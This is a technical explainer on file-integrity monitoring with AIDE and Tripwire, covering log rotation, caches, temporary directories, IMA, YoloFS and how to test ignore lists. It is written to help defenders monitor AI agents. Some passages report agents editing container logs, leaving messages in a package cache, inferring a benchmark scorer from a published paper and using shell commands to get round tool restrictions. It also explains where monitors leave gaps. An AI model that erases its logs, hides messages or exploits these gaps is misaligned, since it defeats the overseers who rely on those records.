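The `growing` attribute doesn't add a hash to a rule. AIDE's built-in attribute group `>`, which the manual page describes as "Growing file", contains `growing` and the size but no hash, so it would miss an altered byte 500 just as Tripwire's template does. An administrator who chose `>` for its description would need to add a hash to detect that change.

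AIDE also needs the log itself. It can compare two saved databases without looking at the disk, but it then ignores `growing` when comparing hashes. A database has only a hash of the whole file, which can't be used to work out the hash of the first 1,000 bytes. The same limit applies to a state diff between two lists of hashes. An evaluator who wants to tell added text from altered text has to keep a copy of the log, or hash its old part while the file still exists.

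### One log through seven rotations

Most Linux systems rotate their logs with a program called logrotate, which renames the old log, compresses it and eventually deletes it. Kim and Spafford considered a new inode number on a log a cause for alarm, but renaming the log and starting a new one produces exactly that. AIDE's manual page has a set of sample rules that should allow these steps without a report and still reveal tampering:

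| File in `/var/log` | Stage in the log's life | Attributes added to `Full` |
|---|---|---|
| `foo.log` | Active | `growing`, `ANF`, `I` |
| `foo.log.1` | Renamed, not yet compressed | none |
| `foo.log.2.gz` | Newly compressed | `compressed`, `I` |
| `foo.log.3.gz` to `foo.log.5.gz` | Renamed again at each rotation | `I` |
| `foo.log.6.gz` | Next to be deleted | `ARF` |

Every rule contains `Full`, a group that covers nearly everything AIDE can record about a file, including its hashes.

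Suppose logrotate runs at midnight and AIDE at 6 a.m., and the administrator accepts the new database after every scan. On Monday morning, `foo.log` has 1,000 bytes, and by midnight it has 1,600. logrotate then renames it `foo.log.1`, and the service starts writing to a new `foo.log`.

On Tuesday morning, AIDE finds that `foo.log.1` has the inode number that Monday's baseline gives for `foo.log`. Because the `I` attribute is set, AIDE treats `foo.log.1` as a renamed file and compares it with the baseline entry for `foo.log`. Its first 1,000 bytes still match. `ANF`, which allows new files, keeps the new `foo.log` out of the report. The new database has a hash of all 1,600 bytes of `foo.log.1`, so AIDE should report any later edit to that file.

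On Tuesday night, logrotate compresses `foo.log.1` into `foo.log.2.gz`. The compressed file has a different inode number, size and hash, so AIDE can't use any of these to recognise it. The `compressed` attribute makes AIDE unpack the file, hash the text and look for that hash in the baseline, where it is listed under `foo.log.1`. If a single character had changed, AIDE would find no match. AIDE can unpack only gzip files, so this won't work if logrotate uses another format.

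The next four rotations only change the number in the name, from 2 to 6, and `I` covers these too. Logrotate deletes the file at the seventh rotation. `ARF`, which allows removed files, keeps the deletion out of the report.

`I` works only if the old and new names are in the same directory and their rules check the same ordinary attributes. Which rule contains `I` also seems to matter. According to the manual page, AIDE starts from the new file and searches for the old one, which suggests that `I` belongs in the rule for the new name. In the sample, however, `I` is in the rule for every file that logrotate will rename without compressing at the next rotation. The rules for `foo.log.1` and `foo.log.6.gz` don't have it, although logrotate renames a file to each of those names. An administrator who writes similar rules should probably copy this arrangement and then force a rotation to test it.

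The rules also seem to depend on a fresh baseline. If the administrator left Monday's baseline in place until Wednesday, after two rotations, `foo.log.1` would be a file that didn't exist on Monday. AIDE wouldn't find its inode number in the baseline and, by the manual page's definitions, should report the file as changed. The daily job in Debian's package doesn't replace the baseline by default, so a log that rotates every night could appear in the reports from the second night onwards.

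AIDE could recognise renamed files long before it could check a log that had grown. Its release history lists `I`, `ANF` and `ARF` under version 0.11, but `growing` and `compressed` only under 0.18. In the meantime, Debian's rules for active logs checked no hashes. According to Debian's configuration file, this older method caused false reports and was no longer necessary after 0.18. Debian (2026) removed it in a package version dated 2 June. In the same version, Debian dropped the old rotation rule for the security tool Tiger and asked Tiger users to send in a working configuration.

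### Rotations that AIDE cannot follow

The manual page lists three cases that the sample rules don't handle. All three are still in the January 2026 edition that Debian publishes for version 0.19.3.

Logrotate's `copytruncate` option copies the log to a new name and then cuts the original to zero bytes. Some administrators need this so that the service can keep writing to the same open file. `foo.log` keeps its inode, so AIDE finds a log that has lost its contents and a copy with an unfamiliar inode number. An intruder who emptied the log would leave it in the same state. The manual page recommends avoiding the option, but *aide.logrotate*, an older CentOS packaging file, uses it to rotate AIDE's own logs.

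Tripwire's plain log template has the opposite problem because it ignores the log's size and checks its inode number. An ordinary rotation therefore causes a report about the log itself, but `copytruncate` doesn't.

The check also fails if logrotate compresses the log as soon as it renames it. AIDE unpacks the file and hashes all 1,600 bytes, but the baseline has only the hash of the first 1,000, and AIDE ignores the old size when it checks a compressed file. The `delaycompress` option solves this by leaving the log uncompressed until the next rotation, which gives AIDE time to record the log's final hash.

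The remaining case is a log that stays empty, which is common on little-used web servers. Every file in the series then has the same hash, so AIDE can't match the old files to the new ones. The manual page suggests having logrotate write a timestamp at the start of each new log. Launchpad's *0.18.1 1*, a changelog for the Debian package, includes a fix for "empty growing files", so either the fix covers only part of the problem or the manual page is out of date.

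Other set-ups need different rules. According to the comments in AIDE's configuration file for Debian, logrotate may put dates in the file names, keep old logs in another directory or leave them uncompressed. `I` doesn't work if old logs are moved to another directory, because it requires both names to be in the same directory.

Dates in file names make rules harder to write because each rotation creates a new name. Since 2008, Debian has set a variable to the current year, which rules can use to cover only this year's files. This keeps the patterns narrow but causes a burst of reports every January. When Haber introduced the variable, he found rules in the package that still covered only files from 2006.

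All of these failures produce unwanted reports, which is safer than missing a change. But an administrator who gets tired of the reports may exclude the log, and changes to it would then go unseen. Changing how logrotate treats that log would usually be better, if the service can work with a new file.

### What the rules still let through

In the sample, `ANF` applies only to `/var/log/foo.log`, so it hides very little. But an administrator with fifty logs might prefer a single rule for every name in `/var/log` that ends in `.log`. AIDE would then silently accept any new regular file with such a name, including a program.

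`ARF` has a similar effect at the other end of the series, so AIDE won't report it if somebody deletes `foo.log.6.gz` early. AIDE also can't identify who rotated the logs, so one extra rotation by hand would look the same as the scheduled one, and the oldest log would disappear a day early.

AIDE also doesn't check whether the text added to a log is true. Anyone who can write to the log can add a false entry, and an intruder who controls a service can make it write any number of them. False entries do more harm if another program acts on the log, such as the tool described earlier that blocks addresses with too many failed logins. To catch a false entry, the administrator would need a tool that analyzes the content of log entries, or another record to compare the entry with.

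The most serious gap is that `growing` protects only the text that was in the log at the baseline. An intruder most wants to remove the entries about the intrusion, which were written later. Ellen's intruder logged in at 3 a.m. and deleted the audit files before leaving. A monitor with the rules above would have reported the missing files. If the intruder had deleted only that night's lines, the older text would still have matched the baseline and AIDE would have reported nothing.

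More frequent baselines would narrow this gap. If the administrator accepts a new database every day, an entry written at a random time is unprotected for 12 hours on average, compared with about 15 days for a monthly baseline. But replacing the baseline this often conflicts with the advice to do so only by hand and after careful reading. One compromise would be to track the logs in a separate database and renew it every day, while leaving the baseline for system programs unchanged. AIDE can read its baseline from a web address, so neither database has to stay on the monitored machine.

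### What the payment-card standard requires

PCI DSS, a security standard for organisations that handle payment-card data, requires them to monitor their audit logs for changes. WithPCI's *10.3.4 File integrity monitoring or change-detection mechanisms is used on audit logs* reproduces the requirement from version 4.0.1. The monitoring is meant to ensure that "existing log data cannot be changed without generating alerts".

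The guidance printed with the requirement, under "Good Practice", recommends alerts when somebody changes or deletes existing log data, and no alert when a program adds new data. AIDE's `growing` attribute makes the same distinction. The requirement itself doesn't mention new entries, but the requirement in an older version of the standard included the exception for new data, as KirkpatrickPrice's *File-Integrity Monitoring* shows. Cloudaware's *10.3.4 File integrity monitoring or change-detection mechanisms is used on audit logs* matches that older requirement, numbered 10.5.5, with the present one.

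The change probably makes little practical difference. A monitor that raised an alert for every new line would meet the requirement as currently worded, but its reports would be too long for anyone to read.

Some of the configurations described earlier would not satisfy it. Red Hat's operator and the OpenStack role exclude all of `/var` by default, which normally includes the logs, so an organisation using either would need another way to detect changes to them. Tripwire's log templates would also fall short because they ignore the hashes. AIDE's rules come closer, but "existing log data" presumably includes a line written five minutes ago, and AIDE can't protect that line until the next baseline.

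Neighbouring requirements help to fill this gap. Requirement 10.3.2 is meant to prevent changes, for example through access controls. WithPCI's *10.3.2 Audit log files are protected to prevent modifications by individuals* explains that intruders often try to edit audit logs to hide their activity. Requirement 10.3.3, also reproduced by WithPCI, calls for prompt backups of the logs to a central server or to media that are difficult to modify.

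### Copying logs to another machine

A service can send each log entry to a second machine as it writes the entry. An intruder who later takes over the first machine can edit the local log, but can't change the copy without also getting into the second machine. Each entry is then unprotected only until it leaves the first machine, usually for seconds instead of hours.

A copy is also more informative than a hash. AIDE can report that the first 1,000 bytes of a log have changed, but not what they contained before. With a copy, an investigator can compare the two versions line by line and recover the original. But if nobody reads the copy or compares it with the local log, the alteration may go unnoticed for as long as it would have without the copy.

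Copying logs to a second machine also copies any false entries, and an intruder with administrator rights can stop the copying. An alert when entries stop arriving would help, though a quiet service that writes nothing for hours could also trigger it. The settings that control the copying rarely change, so a file-integrity monitor can check them strictly and report an edit at the next scan.

Copies also help keep logs longer. PCI DSS requires logs to be kept for at least 12 months, with three months immediately available, according to *r10.2 Centralize and protect logs against tampering*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS. The sample series above has one active log and six old ones, so with nightly rotation it goes back only about a week. AWS recommends central storage and a feature of its logging service that checks whether log files have changed. It sells both, but its advice agrees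 with the requirement for prompt backups.

Even a hash of a log is useful if it is kept elsewhere. According to Debian's *aide 0.19.3 1 NEWS* (2024), the AIDE package's daily e-mail has included a checksum of AIDE's log file since 2010. An administrator who has to read the rest of a shortened report on the monitored machine can use the checksum to tell whether anybody has since edited the log.

When monitoring an AI agent, keeping a copy of the logs on another machine matters more than the `growing` attribute. If AIDE builds its baseline at 6:00 a.m. and an agent works from 10:00 to 10:30 a.m., every log line about the session is newer than the baseline. An agent whose account can write to a log could therefore delete those lines without causing a report. Some of OpenAI's agents edited the logs in their containers in July 2026. An evaluator can guard against this by sending each entry to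 a machine the agent can't access while the session is running.

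## What can be checked in caches and temporary directories?

AIDE can check a growing log because the text already in it should never change. Most files in caches and temporary directories have no such fixed part, since programs may create, rewrite or delete them at any time. An administrator can still check a file's name, type, owner and permissions, search it for program code, record which process wrote it, or stop the machine from running it. Clearing the directory regularly limits how long a hidden file can stay there.

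A few volatile files keep the same contents each time a service recreates them. One is `/var/lib/nfs/etab`, which lists the directories that a file server shares. For these files, AIDE's manual page suggests the `VarInode` attribute mask, which ignores the inode number and timestamps but still checks the hash. An administrator who excluded the whole directory would lose that check.

### Names, file types and permissions

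Suppose that a service makes small previews of pictures and stores them in `/var/cache/thumbs`. It runs under its own account, `thumbs`, and gives each preview a name made of the digits 0–9 and the letters a–f, followed by `.png`. The administrator has excluded the directory with `!/var/cache/thumbs`. These lines could replace the exclusion:

```
OwnerMode = p+u+g+ftype
VarDir = OwnerMode+n+i+X

/var/cache/thumbs$ d VarDir
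/var/cache/thumbs/[0-9a-f]+[.]png$ f OwnerMode+ANF+ARF
/var/cache/thumbs 0 R
```

The first two lines define attribute groups suggested in the manual page. `OwnerMode` covers permissions, owner, group and file type, and `VarDir` suits a directory whose contents change. The rule for previews applies only to regular files (`f`) and lets them be added or removed without a report. The last rule covers everything else under that path. The administrator includes the `0` to show that the rule is meant for every file type, because AIDE can optionally warn about rules without a type restriction.

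Four new entries appear in the directory before the next scan:

| New entry | What it is | Rule that applies | Reported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `3fa9.png` | A preview | Previews | no |
| `helper` | A program | Everything else | yes |
| `77c0.png` | A symbolic link to a file elsewhere | Everything else | yes |
| `b21e.png` | A program with a preview's name | Previews | no |

The old exclusion would have hidden all four entries. The new rules omit the ordinary preview and report two of the other three. They miss `b21e.png` because its name and file type are both correct.

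AIDE would miss `b21e.png` even if it had the wrong owner or permissions. AIDE compares a file's attributes with an earlier record, and a new file has none. If somebody later changed the file's permissions, AIDE would report that, provided the administrator had accepted a database that included the file. Rules can specify a file type or a type of file system, but not an owner. The standard `find` command can fill this gap:

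```
find /var/cache/thumbs -type f \( ! -user thumbs -o -perm /111 \)
```

This lists every regular file that belongs to another account or is executable. It should normally print nothing, so it gives the administrator little extra to read. It would still miss a non-executable file that the service itself wrote.

Restricting a rule by file system is useful for `/tmp`. Many Linux machines keep this directory on tmpfs, a file system that stores files in memory and loses them at a restart. From version 0.19, an administrator can write `-/tmp$ =tmpfs`, which excludes `/tmp` only while it is on tmpfs. If a configuration error puts `/tmp` on disk, where files survive a restart, the exclusion no longer applies, and the files will appear in the report as long as a broader rule covers `/tmp`.

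### Looking inside new files

Many file formats begin with fixed bytes. A PNG picture starts with an eight-byte signature, and a compiled Linux program starts with the byte 7F followed by the letters ELF. A scanner that reads the start of `b21e.png` would therefore find a program instead of a picture. This takes little time because the scanner doesn't have to read the whole file.

Checking that files have the expected format is more effective than searching for programs. A search can miss a script, which is plain text and need not begin with any particular bytes, or an encrypted program, which looks like random data. The malware that Mandiant found in a directory skipped by Ivanti's checker was encrypted, so a search for executable formats would probably have missed it. A rule that allowed only valid images in an image cache would flag both a script and an encrypted file. But it would accept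 a file disguised as a valid image, and this kind of rule is hard to apply to `/tmp`, where programs may legitimately write almost anything.

A scan for byte patterns from known malware could find a malicious script that has no recognisable header, though not a new one.

False alarms depend on what the cache normally holds. Flagging every program would work in a preview cache, which should never contain one, but not in a package manager's cache, which contains little else. Even a low error rate can produce many false alarms in a busy directory. If a cache received 10,000 files a day and the scanner wrongly flagged one in 1,000, the administrator would get ten false alarms a day, or 3,650 a year. If the scanner also found one intruder's program that year, only one alert in 3,651 would be genuine.

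A scanner can take its list of new files from the monitor. Since version 0.18, AIDE has been able to write reports in JSON, which other programs can easily read. The administrator could remove `ANF` from the preview rule, send the resulting list to the scanner and read only its alerts. Both programs would still miss files that appeared and disappeared between two scans.

### Recording which process wrote the file

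The operating system can record a file's origin when a process creates it, so the record remains even if the file is soon gone. In the example, only the preview service should write files in `/var/cache/thumbs`. If a shell started by the web server wrote `b21e.png`, the record would look suspicious even though the file's name doesn't.

MITRE ATT&CK's *Detection Strategy for File/Path Exclusions* (DET0051, 2025) recommends this kind of check for paths that antivirus programs skip. It advises defenders to look for files that appear there and to link them to an unusual parent process (the process that started the one writing the file) or to later execution. The strategy has separate versions for Windows, Linux and macOS, each with suggested log sources. The Linux source is auditd, which records system calls such as those that open or create a file.

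The strategy leaves several settings to the defender. In the Windows version, these include a list of processes that normally write to the excluded paths, which is meant to reduce false alarms. The Linux version describes the excluded directories as places "where files should rarely change", but one of its examples is `/tmp`, where files change often. An alert for every new file there would be useless, so detection has to rely mainly on linking the file to a suspicious process or to later execution.

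The Linux version also links a new file to later execution or network activity only within a set time window. A one-hour window would have missed the link in the Kaseya attack, where the delay was about 94 minutes. A longer window catches more delayed attacks but also links more unrelated events. Matching the exact file, rather than any activity on the machine, should make a long window practical, because few files in a temporary directory ever run.

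The defender also has to make sure that the log covers the path. MITRE ATT&CK notes that intruders may put files in directories that auditd's own rules exclude. If auditd skips the same directory as the integrity monitor, the log won't show who wrote there. MITRE gives no detection or false-alarm rates for any of the three versions.

A trusted process can also write a harmful file, as Kaseya's service did. When OpenAI's agents left messages in the package service's cache, the file system's record would normally have listed the package service as the writer. The defender would need the service's request log to trace a message to an agent.

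Some developers record changes in the software that connects a language model to its tools. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes OPENDEV, a coding agent that saves a file's earlier contents before each change so that the user can undo it. Its in-memory undo log covers only changes made with the agent's own file tools, so a script that the agent starts from the shell could write to a cache without adding an entry. OPENDEV also takes a Git snapshot at every step that modifies files, but Git normally skips new files that match the project's `.gitignore`, which often lists caches and build output.

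The coding agent yolop refuses to write to certain build and dependency directories, but its sandbox for shell commands leaves the whole workspace and `/tmp` writable, so a shell command could apparently still change most of the protected directories. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analyses 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In 77 of them, shell commands were a way around the rules on the agent's own tools.

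### Refusing to run the file

Detecting an unapproved program matters less if the machine can't run it. The simplest way to block programs in `/tmp` or a cache is to mount the directory with the `noexec` option, which stops the kernel from starting programs stored there. An application allowlist specifies which programs may run, wherever they are stored. A list of paths is easy to maintain but allows any program placed at an approved path. A list of hashes is stricter, but some hashes go out of date with every software update.

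Linux also has the Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA), which *PDRIMA* (2025) traces to a proposal from 2004. IMA can measure a file, which means hashing it when a process runs or reads it and adding the hash to a list for later inspection. It can also appraise a file, which means comparing it with a stored hash or signature and denying access if they don't match. Unlike a daily scan, IMA checks a file when it is used, so it can catch a program that exists for only a minute.

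But IMA has its own ignore list. The Linux kernel documentation's *ima policy* shows that the default policy excludes tmpfs from both measurement and appraisal. If `/tmp` is on tmpfs, IMA would not measure or appraise a program run from there under that policy. Gentoo Wiki's *Integrity Measurement Architecture/Recipes* calls the built-in policies "not very useful on a general-purpose machine" and recommends writing custom rules.

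The usual appraisal setting would also not cover files that an AI agent creates under an ordinary account. *IMA Policy*, in the IMA documentation, says the setting appraises all files owned by root, the administrator's account, but the agent would own the files it creates. A `noexec` mount would complement IMA here because it applies regardless of who owns a file.

Both methods are much weaker against scripts. If a user starts a script by name, the kernel can check the script. If the user runs it through an interpreter, such as Python or a shell, the kernel treats this as an approved program opening a text file. The table is for a system where IMA appraises every program the kernel starts but not every file a program reads, and where nobody has approved the new file.

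| How the file takes effect | `noexec` mount | IMA appraisal | Either one, with an interpreter that checks scripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody starts a compiled program | blocked | blocked | blocked |
| Somebody starts a script by its own name | blocked | blocked | blocked |
| Somebody gives a script to an interpreter | not blocked | not blocked | blocked |
| A program reads false settings | not blocked | not blocked | not blocked |

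The last column relies on a feature described in the Linux kernel documentation's *Executability check*. Before running a script, an interpreter can use the kernel to check whether the file would be allowed to run as a program. The documentation recommends this for Python on servers, where scripts can make any system call and open any file. Each interpreter's developers have to add the check, so an old interpreter on the same machine can still run scripts without it.

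An administrator can start by having the system log the checks without enforcing them, which would show how many legitimate scripts a strict policy would stop, according to a change description in *History log of /linux/Documentation/userspace-api/check_exec.rst*. Patchew's *Add O_DENY_WRITE (complement AT_EXECVE_CHECK)*, a kernel proposal from August 2025, points out that somebody could change a script in the short time between the check and the interpreter reading it. The proposal would let interpreters prevent other processes from writing to the file during that time.

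IMA can also check files that programs read, which would include scripts. *Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (2019) tested a policy that measured every file anyone ran and every file root read. A system called Keylime compared the measurements with an approved list from another machine. When the researchers ran a script that wasn't on the list, Keylime detected it in under a second, and the other servers cut off the affected machine in about three seconds. This was a single staged violation, so it shows how fast the system can respond but not how often it would detect violations.

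*PRA-TLS* (2026) cites experiments with Keylime and IMA in which unexpected operating-system updates made uncompromised machines fail the check. The experiments also found five weaknesses that could let an attacker avoid detection. Generating policies automatically as the software changed reduced these problems. *PDRIMA* points out that IMA depends on a sound kernel, so an intruder who controls the kernel can undermine IMA.

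These controls suit a server that runs the same programs every day. They are harder to apply to a coding agent, which often has to write and run new scripts. A strict allowlist would block the agent's tests, and approving every new file would defeat the purpose of the list. It may be more practical to let the agent run new code inside its container but not on the host machine.

### Caches that hold code

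Some caches hold code that a program loads automatically, so blocking that code from running would defeat the purpose of the cache. In principle, the administrator can check the code against its source. By default, each compiled copy in a Python cache includes the modification time and size of its source file, and Python recompiles the file if either has changed. Python can store a hash of the source instead.

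Both methods are meant to find out-of-date copies. They check the source version recorded in a copy, but not whether somebody has since altered the compiled code. To detect such changes, the administrator would have to recompile the source in a clean place with the same version of Python and compare the results. Small harmless differences could cause false alarms, so it is often simpler to delete the cache and let Python rebuild it from source files that the monitor already watches.

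An administrator can also prevent the problem by letting only the installer write to the cache. For software in a system directory, the installer can compile everything once, and the monitor can then treat the compiled files like any other program. This doesn't work for a project that an agent is editing, because the source changes throughout the session.

### Clearing the directory

Deleting everything in a directory avoids having to tell good files from bad ones. It works best for caches and temporary files because programs should be able to work without them. Putting `/tmp` on tmpfs clears it at every restart, but *Virtual filesystems in Linux* warns that the files take up memory and that very large ones can crash a machine.

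A server may run for months without a restart, so clearing these directories every night would greatly reduce how long a file could stay hidden there. Many Linux systems delete temporary files only after they have gone unused for a set number of days, so a file that a scheduled job reads every day might never be deleted.

Clearing also has drawbacks. Services may run slowly while they rebuild their caches, and some programs fail if a temporary file disappears while they are using it. Clearing also removes evidence. If the monitor records names and hashes before each clearing, an investigator can at least find out later that a certain file was there. Keeping a copy of any file that the other checks flagged would be even better.

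A program started from `/tmp` can keep running after its file is deleted, and it may already have copied itself to a home directory. It is safer to give each AI agent session its own temporary directory and to stop all of the session's processes before deleting that directory. This would not clear any storage that the sessions share.

### Holding an agent's changes for review

A file system can also hold back all of an agent's changes until a person accepts them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* presents YoloFS, which researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, Microsoft Research and Iowa State University built to do this. When an agent opens an existing file for writing, YoloFS makes a copy in a separate store, and the agent changes only the copy. If the agent deletes a file, YoloFS hides it from the agent but leaves it in place.

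After each command, YoloFS shows the agent a summary of the files the command created, changed or deleted. It also takes a snapshot, so the agent can return to an earlier state if something looks wrong. At the end of the session, the user sees the combined changes and decides whether to commit them to the real file system, which the agent cannot do itself.

The researchers tested this on 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage. In one, a code formatter also deleted two documents and rewrote two source files. Some commands were readable scripts, and others were compiled programs without source code. The researchers ran Claude Code with and without YoloFS, and three other coding agents without it.

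| Agent | Undid the damage itself | Left the changes for the user to review | Asked the user before the damage | Did the damage | Failed to run the command |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 8 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Code | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Codex | 0 | 0 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Copilot | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 2 |

Codex's result looks better than it is. Codex asked for permission because its sandbox had blocked the command, and its request showed the command but not the damage it would do, so a user could easily have agreed.

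The difference between the two Claude Code rows is large, and nobody had told the agent to look for damage. But the sample is small. With eight successes in 11, the usual 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 43% to 90%. In the three remaining tasks, no real user reviewed the changes, so the test doesn't show how often a person would have rejected them.

Those three tasks are the most relevant to caches and temporary directories. In one, the agent saw that a deployment script had deleted the source directory and took this as normal. In the other two, it accepted overwritten settings files as expected. The agent recognized damage when it clashed with the task, such as when a formatter deleted documents. A new file in a cache would rarely clash with the task, and none of the 11 tasks tested for such a file.

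YoloFS had little effect on ordinary work. In 112 routine tasks, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with it and 98% without it, which suggests that the agent seldom undid harmless changes by mistake. However, each task was a single operation, such as copying or deleting a file, so there were few chances for such a mistake. Claude Code had to consult the user 0.4 times per task with YoloFS and 0.9 times without it. YoloFS read and wrote a large file at within 2% of the speed of ext4, the Linux file system underneath it. In a test based on real work on the Linux kernel, YoloFS added about 3.5 seconds, the time it took to commit more than 100,000 files.

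YoloFS's *Design and implementation* states that the system covers the entire root file system "to ensure completeness", and neither it nor the paper describes a list of paths to exclude from the summaries. The researchers criticise Git for skipping the files in `.gitignore`, which they say are often sensitive. However, the summaries give only the net result, so they omit a temporary file that a command creates and then deletes, although YoloFS's journal of individual changes records it. YoloFS also can't hold back a change that the agent makes through a service on another machine.

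Without an ignore list, the summary can become as long as Ellen's reports. Reviewing 100,000 changed files after a kernel build, at two seconds each, would take the user almost 56 hours. Most of those files would be build output, which the user would soon want to filter out.

*StagedWorkspace* (2026) describes a similar system for agents that work on office documents, with a safer way to shorten the list. The system leaves files that its document parser generates out of the journal, but regenerates them from the accepted documents when the user commits the changes. If an agent altered one of these files, the review would not show the change, but the commit would erase it. The agent could still use the altered file until then. The same approach could work for compiled code and other build output if the machine can rebuild them from reviewed files.

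## Should the ignore list be secret, and how can it be tested?

Even with these checks, a monitor will skip some places, and an intruder who knows which ones can make changes there. This seems a good reason to keep the ignore list secret, but Kim and Spafford left Tripwire's database unencrypted and let any user read it. They said that it "contains nothing that would aid an intruder in subverting Tripwire". With encryption, somebody would have had to type in a key at 3 a.m. every night. An open database also let ordinary users run Tripwire themselves and let software vendors include a database with their products.

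Some administrators went to great lengths to hide Tripwire. On one machine, the job scheduler started it through a chain of three scripts. Kim and Spafford doubted that this was necessary or even desirable. Spafford had heard of an underground publication that told intruders to take special care on machines with Tripwire, so advertising it might deter them, even on machines that didn't run it. This supports announcing the monitor, which an administrator can do without revealing what it skips.

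Lehti and colleagues are stricter about AIDE. They tell administrators to keep the configuration file off the monitored machine because an attacker could read and alter it. They also say the read-only medium that holds the file should be accessible only during a check. Since nobody can alter a read-only medium, restricting access to it mainly stops people from reading the file.

### What the database reveals

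Anyone who can read Tripwire's database can work out most of the ignore list. Each entry contains a file's attributes and hashes, its attribute mask, and the configuration line that produced the entry, so a reader can see which logs somebody could rewrite without Tripwire reporting it. If a file is on the disk but has no entry, Tripwire either skips it or hasn't yet recorded it.

Kim and Spafford's claim is still true in a narrower sense. The database holds no password or key, and reading it doesn't help anyone alter a fully monitored program without Tripwire reporting the change. But an intruder who only wants somewhere to leave a file doesn't have to subvert Tripwire.

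The database could also expose an administrator's trap files, which Kim and Spafford suggested giving tempting names such as `master-passwords`. Tripwire's read-only template ignores access times, but Tripwire has to watch them for trap files, so these files would stand out to anyone who searched the database. As of 1994, Kim and Spafford had not heard of anyone using trap files successfully.

### How much secrecy is worth

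Secrecy does little for an administrator who uses a published default list, because an intruder can read the same list elsewhere. It protects only local changes. For example, if the default excludes all of `/var/cache` and an administrator has replaced this with narrow rules, an intruder who relies on the default may leave a file in a monitored place. This advantage takes almost no effort to keep, but it disappears if the intruder can read the local rules.

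Rules are hard to hide on the machine that uses them, as later versions of Tripwire show. ManKier's *twpolicy man page* describes an installation that creates an encoded, signed policy file and puts a plain-text copy in the same directory. Tripwire's documentation advises deleting the plain copy, but Safari Books Online's *Displaying the Policy and Configuration* gives a one-line command that prints the policy. The signature is more useful than the encoding because installing a new policy requires the site's key and passphrase.

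Hiding the list can also inconvenience defenders. Microsoft's Defender antivirus has a setting that hides its exclusions even from local administrators, according to Tenable's *Control whether exclusions are visible to local users*. In February, Microsoft (2026) announced that from March, machines under one of its management systems would no longer store exclusions in readable form in the registry. Any monitoring script that read them there would stop working, and administrators would have to use PowerShell commands instead.

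The evaluator can keep the ignore list outside an AI agent's container, since the comparison can run elsewhere after the agent has finished. If the evaluator has published the list with the benchmark, a model may already have learned it in training. Some agents in the ExploitGym incident had based their expectations of the scorer on a published paper.

### Protecting the list from changes

Anyone who can edit the ignore list can create a gap without having to find one, so the list needs protection from changes whether or not it is secret. *Introducing tamper protection for exclusions* (Bregman, 2023) describes a Defender feature that applies only the exclusions an organisation sets through Microsoft's management service and ignores any that another process adds.

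To protect its attribute masks, Tripwire's first version applied the copies stored in the baseline, which Kim and Spafford expected administrators to keep on read-only media. If somebody later changed the mask for `/etc/passwd` in the configuration file from "read-only" to "ignore everything", Tripwire would still report a change to `/etc/passwd`.

This works only for files that are already in the baseline, as the table shows.

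| Later edit to the configuration | File already in the baseline | File created after the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| A looser mask for its directory | Tripwire still applies the stored mask | Tripwire reports the file, then applies the looser mask once the administrator accepts it |
| An exclusion for its directory | Tripwire should report the file as deleted | Tripwire does not report the file |

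In a temporary directory, administrators most need to know about new files, so the configuration needs the same protection as the baseline. Tripwire could read both files from another machine, and users most often told Kim and Spafford that they used a closely watched "secure server" for this.

Updates are a weak point because the protected files have to be writable for a while, and an intruder could substitute a different database during that time. Kim and Spafford recommend putting the machine into single-user mode, which keeps other people from logging in, before installing a new database. An administrator who changes the ignore list should take the same care.

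The configuration often stays on the machine. Red Hat's *Checking integrity with AIDE* has administrators edit it in `/etc` and recommends read-only media for "additional security". An administrator who leaves the file on the machine can at least store a hash of it elsewhere and check the file against that hash before each scan.

### Testing with marker files

An administrator can easily misread an ignore list, as with the pattern that was meant to skip old logs but also skipped the current one. A more reliable test is to make harmless changes in the excluded places and see whether anybody notices.

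NIST, the US standards institute, includes a similar test for antivirus programs in SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls. An organisation introduces code it knows to be benign, then checks that the program detects it and that a report follows. FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, lists the test as control SI-3(6) in *System and Information Integrity (SI)* but doesn't include it in any of its three baselines, or sets of required controls.

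For a file-integrity monitor, the test could go like this:

1. Give each marker a unique name or line of text, and record its path, hash and time of creation on another machine. If somebody finds a suspicious file later, they can check whether it was part of the test.
2. Put at least one marker in every excluded path and one in a place that the monitor should certainly watch. If the monitor misses the latter, the scan or the reporting has failed, and the other results can't be trusted.
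3. Wait for the normal scheduled checks, so that the test includes the schedule and the delivery of the reports.
4. Record which check reported each marker, when it did so, and whether a person responded.
5. Remove the markers before anyone accepts a new baseline.

Each marker has to suit the check it tests. A text file is enough to test a rule about names, but testing a malware scanner requires a harmless file that the scanner is designed to detect. To test the rule for a log without altering the real records, the administrator can create a separate test log that the same rule covers.

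An example host uses the rules from the previous two sections. AIDE checks the log with `growing` and a hash, applies the narrow rules to the picture cache, and excludes `/tmp`, which is mounted with `noexec`. A nightly script checks that the files in the cache are valid pictures. A second machine receives every log entry and compares its copy with the local log each morning. The table shows the results these rules should produce.

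| Place | Marker | AIDE | Other check | Does anyone receive a report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `/etc` | New text file | reports it | none | yes |
| Test log | Old line altered | reports it | log comparison reports it | yes |
| Test log | Line added since the baseline, then deleted | misses it | log comparison reports it | yes |
| Cache | Text file called `marker` | reports it | picture check reports it | yes |
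| Cache | Text file called `0000.png` | misses it | picture check reports it | yes |
| `/tmp` | Text file | misses it | none | no |
| `/tmp` | Small program, started by name | misses it | `noexec` blocks it | no |

AIDE misses four of the seven markers, and the other checks report two of those. Of the remaining two, the small program can't run, but nothing reports failed attempts to run it, so the administrator might add an alert for them. Nothing detects the text file in `/tmp`. This may be acceptable if programs only store scratch data there, but not if an AI agent reads old notes from that directory.

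A single successful test doesn't show that a person will notice the next change. A reader who notices 80% of the important lines in the reports would have a 0.8⁵, or about 33%, chance of noticing all five of the reported markers, and so would pass about a third of such tests. The administrator should repeat the test at irregular intervals without telling the reader when.

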